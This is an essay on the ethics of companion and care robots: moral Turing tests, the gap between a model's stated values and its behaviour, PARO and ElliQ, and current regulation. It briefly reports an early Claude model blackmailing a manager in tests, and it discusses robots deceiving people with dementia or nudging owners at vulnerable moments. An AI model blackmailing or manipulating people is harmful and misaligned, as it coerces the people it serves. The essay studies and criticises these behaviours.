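Thomas and Hussain make a simpler objection to the moral Turing test. Calling an act right is different from doing it, since someone can sincerely say that helping people is good and never help anyone. Gonier and colleagues recall an experiment by the psychologist John Darley, in which seminary students on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan were less likely to stop for a person in need if they were running late. Talat and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they had to act in virtual reality than when they answered in writing.

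Language models show similar gaps. Almost any current model will say blackmail is wrong if asked, yet an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed a manager in some of Sofroniew and colleagues' 2026 tests. Some chatbots that Jared Moore and colleagues tested in 2025 missed a hint in conversation that someone was suicidal, though they would presumably have given good advice if someone had described a suicidal person to them.

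These comparisons rest partly on a guess about what the models would have said. In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues measured both sides of a similar gap, though for facts rather than morals. The warm models they tested made mistakes with sad users that scores on standard tests did not show.

A direct test would give one model the kitchen story twice. The model would first read the story and say what a robot should do. It would then control a simulated robot in the same situation, with the daughter on the phone and no hint that the situation involved a moral choice. If the model recommended keeping the confidence in 95 runs out of 100 but kept it in only 60, the gap between its advice and its behavior would be 35 percentage points.

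Testers would then want to know why the model revealed the secret. It may have failed to recognize that the daughter's casual question touched on one, or it may have recognized this and told her anyway because its training rewarded full and helpful answers. Testers could find out by stopping the simulation just before the reply and asking the model whether anyone had requested silence. The first fault calls for better attention, but the second is one of priorities, and even extensive moral instruction might not correct it.

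### What a test in a home would need

In all these tests, someone has already written the story and chosen which facts to include. A robot in a kitchen hears a thud and sees a woman walking oddly. It has to work out that she fell, and that when she says "Don't fuss" she is asking it to keep quiet. A robot could score perfectly on the written pairs and still fail at home because it mistook the thud for a dropped pan.

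A written test also determines when the model answers. In a home, much of the skill is choosing when to speak or act, and doing nothing counts as an answer. The robot might be right to ask about the fall but wrong to ask while a cleaner is in the room. Testers would therefore have to record what the robot didn't do as well as what it said.

A companion robot would face some moral choices before anyone spoke. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics* asks whether a care system should monitor its user at all times, which sets her autonomy and privacy against her health and her relatives' concerns. Unlike a chatbot, which knows only what people type, a robot with a camera has to treat her properly even when she has forgotten it is there. *Moral competency in autonomous agents* adds that designers cannot anticipate every situation in which a robot might do harm, so a test limited to the situations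 they foresee would miss the ones that matter most.

*Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test* describes an in-person test that asked people to tell whether a person was controlling Sony's robot dog AIBO. This test also measures resemblance, not moral understanding, but researchers could similarly watch how a robot acts in the paired cases. Actors in a furnished flat could stage each pair with the same fall and the same phone call, changing only whether the woman seems confused afterwards.

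This would be slow. Twenty pairs make forty scenes, and running each one once, at half an hour per scene, would take twenty hours. Testers would need to repeat each scene several times, because robots and language models do not behave identically every time. They could save time by first running thousands of written variations, then staging the ones on which the model gave inconsistent answers, along with a few on which it seemed certain.

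A pass would apply only to the version of the robot that was tested. If its maker updated the language model overnight, the woman's robot would look the same in the morning, but nobody would yet know whether it would still keep her secret.

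## Is it right to give people a robot that seems to care?

A woman in a nursing home outside Boston was sad because her son had broken off contact with her. As she sat with PARO, the robotic seal, she came to believe it was sad too. She stroked it and told it, "It's tough out there." Sherry Turkle, an MIT researcher who studies people's relationships with computers, was recording the session. In *Diary*, Turkle (2006) writes that the woman felt understood although PARO "understood nothing", and asks whether such a "fundamentally deceitful interchange" can be good for anyone. She accepts that people will react differently, writing in a passage quoted in Discover's *The Turkle Test* that an observer might be pleased to see residents telling robots their life stories, or might see people "showering affection into thin air".

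### A benefit that rests on a false belief

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, objected to AIBO, a robot dog that Sony's publicity called "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*, extended the objection to robots that care for older people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot makes someone feel cared for only if she believes, perhaps unconsciously, that it cares about her.
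2. The robot does not care about her.
3. People want to be cared for, and not just to believe that they are.
4. So the robot does not give her what she wants, and her happiness does not make her better off.
5. Anyone who deceives her on purpose, even to make her happy, treats her as an object to be managed.

The third step draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In Sparrow's version, we connect our grandparents to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are dancing and skiing, while they lie in a drab room that hardly anyone visits. They would be delighted, but few of us would think we had treated them well. Sparrow adds that if happiness were all that mattered, it would be simpler to give lonely people drugs.

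The argument applies only to robots that feel nothing. Sparrow accepts that befriending a robot with a real personality would presumably not be wrong. If Asada's project succeeded, it would therefore answer the objection, but it would also create a robot that might suffer.

The third step is persuasive, but the fourth is too strong. If stroking PARO eases a woman's pain, she has less pain, whatever she believes about the seal. Sparrow and Sparrow concede that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad. A deceived person lacks something she wants, and how much she lacks depends on what she believes, but the argument does not show that her relief is worthless.

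### Someone who knows it is a machine

Dorothy Elicati, the widow who felt cared for by ElliQ but did not quite trust it with anything personal, evidently knows what ElliQ is. If it comforts her anyway, the first step of the argument seems false.

Sparrow argues that people who love a robot as they would love a pet, while admitting that it is a machine, must have mistaken beliefs at a subconscious level. This is hard to refute because nothing such a person could say would count against it. The same reasoning would also imply that people who cry over characters they know never existed secretly think the characters are real, a conclusion few philosophers draw. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, uses work on why people respond emotionally to fiction to argue that affection for a robot pet need not be sentimental.

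Unlike a novel, however, a robot addresses its owner and remembers her answers. Turkle once thought that people who confided in ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned their statements into questions, were talking to it "as if" it were a person. She later became less sure. Newer machines prompt people to look after them, and people who do so often want the machine to care about them in return. Someone might begin by pretending that the machine cares and gradually come to believe it.

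Sparrow and Sparrow also accept that some people might enjoy a robot without any illusions about it, but they compare this to enjoying an interesting view from a window. The comparison underrates what a robot can do. When Elicati fell, her ElliQ rang her neighbour. An adult who understands what the robot is can decide for herself whether its company is worth having, and the deception objection is not a good reason for anyone else to take the robot away.

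### Someone with dementia

A woman with dementia may be told that PARO is a machine and forget within minutes. If she believes that it is alive and loves her, the first step of the argument is true of her.

Human carers already deceive people with dementia. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) describes "therapeutic lies", which carers tell to get someone to take medicine, prevent aggression or relieve distress. If a woman with dementia asks where her dead mother is, a carer might say that her mother will come tomorrow. The truth could make her grieve as if for the first time, and she might stay upset even after forgetting what she was told. Better language models would make it easier for robots to tell such lies.

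Even if it is sometimes kind for her daughter to lie to her, it may not be as kind for a robot to do so. Her daughter knows her, chooses the lie for that moment, and can stop if it frightens her, whereas a robot's maker would be choosing for thousands of people it had never met. A robot that lied well could also keep her quiet when she had a good reason to complain.

Often the robot would not need to lie. It could say, "You're thinking about your mother. What was she like?" This avoids both the false promise and the news of the death. If she insisted on an answer, it could fetch someone who knew her.

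PARO makes no false statements, but its cries and movements suggest that it is alive. In the trial by Moyle and colleagues, it improved residents' mood little more than a PARO with its robotic features turned off. If an ordinary soft toy would help a resident as much, it should be the first choice, because it gives her less reason to believe that it loves her.

Some relatives also find it demeaning to see an adult cuddle a toy, and Sharkey lists infantilisation among the main objections to PARO. It would help to ask people soon after diagnosis whether they would want such a robot, as it does with decisions about life support. Someone who had asked for the seal because she expected not to mind by then would not be wronged by getting it, unless it later distressed her.

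### A child

*Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) describes an attempt to correct children's beliefs about a robot. Thirty children aged 5 to 13 met Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. One of its arms was broken, and the children wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Cog's main developer then spent about half an hour showing each child how it worked, including the long list of instructions on a computer screen. Within minutes, the children were competing for Cog's attention again.

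So explaining the machinery may not change how a child treats a robot. The children may have understood the explanation and simply wanted to play. Turkle notes that seeing a scan of someone's brain doesn't stop us treating her as a person either. One nine-year-old told Turkle that her Furby, a talking toy, had "a Furby kind of alive, not an animal kind of alive". The child seems to have invented a new category rather than mistaken the toy for an animal.

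According to a Lancaster University course page, Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher, compares such relationships to the ones children have with dolls and teddy bears and adults have with pets. Turkle replies that a teddy bear is passive, so a child has to imagine that it wants a hug, whereas a robot may cry or call out "Hug me!" The robot's maker decides what it will ask for, and may choose whatever keeps the child playing.

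The comparison with pets is also weak, because pets have experiences and welfare and robots don't. Sparrow argues that a dog can share experiences with its owner because it has experiences, and that nobody can be kind to something that has no welfare. A commenter on the forum MetaFilter, in a thread about Turkle's essay *Why these friendly robots can't be good friends to our kids* (2017), replies that children misread pets too, especially less intelligent ones such as hamsters. That is true, but a hamster goes hungry if a child forgets to feed it, and she can learn from this that its needs continue when she is bored. A robot can only imitate this lesson because it has no needs of its own.

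These concerns matter little for a robot that dances for ten minutes while a nurse gives an injection, but more for one that is a child's daily companion. When Turkle's team gave 30 children Furbies to take home, most refused a replacement when theirs broke and wanted the original "cured". Parents who buy a robot that depends on a company's servers should expect to have to explain to their child one day why it has stopped working and can't be repaired.

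### Who stops visiting?

A robot could also harm someone it does not deceive, by giving other people a reason to stay away. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Advanced Care & Aging* (2019) cites an example from Turkle's book *Alone Together*, in which Tim, who visited his mother in a nursing home, said that PARO made it much easier to walk out the door.

Sparrow and Sparrow think that institutions will use robots in the same way. A home could give staff a robot so that they can do more for the same residents, or use it to manage with fewer staff. Sparrow and Sparrow expect the second, because wages made up 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes at the time. They would not give robots even the cleaning, since a cleaner may be the only person a frail woman talks to that day. When she tells the cleaner where she wants her chair, another person takes her wishes seriously, which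 a robot could not do even if it moved the chair.

In reply, the Petrie-Flom Center points out that robots are available at all hours and can support carers whose patience is limited. Few people object to a robot when the alternative is nobody. A robot may even bring people together. Sharkey describes a study in which care home residents talked to one another more when PARO was there than when the home's dog was, or when neither was. Tim may also have visited more often if leaving was less painful.

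Whether a robot displaces human care depends largely on what families and managers do after it arrives, so the findings on heavy users of ChatGPT cannot answer the question alone. A state that pays for robots could record the hours of human help and the number of visits each person receives before and after getting one, and compare the changes with those for similar people on a waiting list. If hours fell relative to the waiting list, the state would be funding a replacement for human care, even if it had not intended to.

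Sparrow and Sparrow propose letting older people decide through a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample spends time questioning experts on both sides before voting. The poll should offer more options than a robot or nobody, such as a human carer who stays for less time. Sparrow and Sparrow expect participants to reject most caring roles for robots, but they might be wrong. Jonathan, a 74-year-old in one of Turkle's nursing homes, said he would rather discuss his problems with a robot, if it were a bit smarter, because it "wouldn't criticise me".

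### Growing used to a companion that asks for nothing

Jonathan's reason may itself be a concern. Friends criticise us, get tired and need help at bad times. Someone used to a companion that never does any of this might become less patient with people who do.

Lanteigne (2019) develops this worry in *Social Robots and Empathy*. She argues that a robot can match its owner's tastes, opinions and religion, so he never has to understand anyone different. Other people then seem needlessly complicated, and he comes to feel moral disgust towards them and treat them as less than human. Each step is possible, but Lanteigne offers no evidence that owning a robot has led anyone through all of them. She also argues that hurting robots could harden people to real pain. If she is right, sympathy for robots and cruelty to them could both reduce empathy for humans, which makes her theory hard to test from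 how people treat their robots.

The closest evidence is Cheng and colleagues' finding that a flattering chatbot made people less willing to make amends after a quarrel. This effect is bad for the other person in the quarrel, and it appeared after one conversation. However, it was caused by the chatbot's agreement rather than the convenience of talking to a machine, so a robot that sometimes disagreed might avoid it.

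Designers could also make a robot more demanding. Sparrow notes that some robot pets already sulk if their owners neglect them, but that sulking removes one of their main advantages over real animals. It makes no real demand on an owner who can switch it off, and many buyers will not want a robot that doesn't let them do so.

Borenstein and Arkin, in *Nudging for Good*, consider whether a robot could instead make people more empathic. They are somewhat hopeful because fiction gets readers to care about people unlike themselves, and pets arguably help children develop empathy. Arkin has also worked on a robot for people with Parkinson's disease, whose faces may not show what they feel. The robot compares its estimate of a patient's shame or embarrassment with its estimate of what the carer has noticed, and intervenes if the two differ greatly. This would direct the carer's attention back to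 the patient rather than to the robot.

An undemanding companion robot is a greater risk to a child who is still learning how to treat other people than to an 85-year-old who has had a lifetime of friendships. A long-term study of families with and without such robots would be far more useful than further argument from either side.

### The power to steer

A robot that can comfort its owner can also detect when she is easiest to persuade. Borenstein and Arkin discuss "nudges", a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein for attempts to guide behaviour without laws or regulations. A speed bump is one example, but a companion robot can do much more, because it can follow its owner around, learn her habits and wait for what Borenstein and Arkin call a "vulnerable moment".

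In their example, a robot that knew of heart disease in its owner's family could suggest giving to a heart charity, look sad if she refused and cheer up if she donated. The money might do good, but she could end up unable to pay her bills. Others might use the same methods for worse ends. A company could sell her something, or a hacker could redirect her donations.

They list ten questions for judging a nudge, several of which would expose the problem with the heart charity. Does the person know it is happening? Can she avoid it? Does it appeal to her reason? Does it mainly benefit someone else? Is she especially easy to manipulate, for instance because of age or illness? A reminder to take a walk passes easily if she has asked for it. The robot's sad eyes do badly because they play on her sympathy for a machine that is not sad.

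It can be right for a robot to influence its owner. A friend who says "Come on, let's go out" is nudging too, and a widow who has stopped eating may need someone to press her. But she can argue with a friend, and usually knows what the friend wants. A robot may be able to persuade her when she can't persuade it, and the company behind it may have reasons she never hears. Telling her about the nudge is necessary but may not protect her, because nudges can work on people who know about them, as Borenstein and Arkin note. The safest rule is that the robot should press her only towards goals she chose when she was not distressed.

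### ElliQ's code of ethics

Intuition Robotics began writing its code of ethics in 2016, before ElliQ existed. According to Berlinger and colleagues, the team asked what kind of AI they would trust to live with their own parents. They also debated whether a relative who paid for the robot should have a claim on its data, and decided the user should control the data. The code now has six principles, which together address all the objections above.

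The ban on passing for human rules out the most obvious kind of deception, and ElliQ is meant to repeat that it is a robot if its owner seems confused. But Turkle's experience with Cog suggests that people can hear such a reminder and still respond as before. The reminder is also in tension with the "caring granddaughter" personality that the company wants ElliQ to have, since people expect a granddaughter to love them. Repeatedly correcting someone with dementia could also be cruel. ElliQ's makers did not design it for people with dementia, so a family should not assume that its rules will suit a relative who has the condition.

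To limit dependence, the robot approaches the user only a set number of times a day and encourages contact with other people, whereas companies usually want to keep people engaged. The effect of these measures depends on how low the limit is and whether the robot suggests ringing a friend the user would like to hear from.

The strongest protections limit how ElliQ can influence its owner. The company promises never to use the robot's relationship with her to sell her more products. If a caregiver suggests a goal, such as more exercise, ElliQ has to get the owner's agreement before promoting it. Under a principle added in 2026, any influence on her behaviour must serve her wellbeing, and her wishes must govern the robot's unprompted advice "when possible", which leaves room for exceptions. A health plan that pays for ElliQ may want her to have a screening she would rather skip, and the ban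 on selling does not cover this.

The rule about keeping medical details private in front of guests works only if the robot notices the guests. It could follow the rule in the living room and still announce the user's tablets because it hadn't noticed a neighbour in the kitchen.

Berlinger and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, studied documents and did not observe the robot. One of the documents, which sets out what ElliQ should never say or do, is an unpublished internal report. They themselves write that ethical principles should be "more than the right words on a website". The company preferred a code to an internal "ethics police" with the power to approve features, so it is unclear who would stop a profitable feature that broke the code.

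Outside researchers could check much of this by staging visits, counting the robot's approaches over several months, and playing an owner who slowly comes to believe that ElliQ loves her. Until someone publishes such tests, the code is evidence only of what the company intends.

### Standards and laws

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a robot can create an illusion of sentience that leads people to trust it too much, and suggest legislation to prevent the harm. Berlinger and colleagues write that the United States still has little AI law comparable to its protections for patients and research participants. They add that ethics committees rarely review products sold directly to consumers, although government agencies did review ElliQ before hosting its pilots.

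Most of the rules that now exist address chatbots or AI in general, and how far they reach physical robots varies.

| Rule | What it asks for | Does it cover physical robots? |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7014, a 2024 engineering standard on emulated empathy | Ethical practices for designing and using systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions | Yes, but it is voluntary |
| The European Union's AI Act | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of age or disability; no inferring emotions from faces or voices at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes, if the robot contains an AI system |
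| New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025 | Regular notices that the companion is not human, and a procedure for signs of suicidal thinking | It has no general exemption for robots, and its definition fits one that remembers its owner and asks unprompted how she feels |
| California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026 | Disclosure where someone could mistake the chatbot for a person, a procedure for suicidal thinking, and extra protection for minors | Probably, if the robot converses and sustains a relationship; it exempts simple voice assistants |
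| China's rules on human-like AI interaction, in force since July 2026 | A December 2025 draft included reminders during long sessions and a ban on imitating an older user's relatives | The draft covered products as well as services, so talking robots would probably count |

The European ban on reading emotions doesn't cover most companion robots, because the people they comfort are at home or in a hospital bed, not at work. But the staff are at work, so a care home's robot could break the law by judging from a nurse's voice that she was losing patience, even though the same judgement about a resident would be allowed. The ban also applies only to emotions inferred from the body, so it wouldn't cover a robot that worked only from a transcript of someone's words.

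The American laws deal mainly with disclosure and suicide risk. They would do little for a widow who already knows her robot is a machine but whose family has stopped visiting. They are also written for machines that converse. PARO does not talk, and telling the woman outside Boston that it was not human would not have changed what she believed about it.
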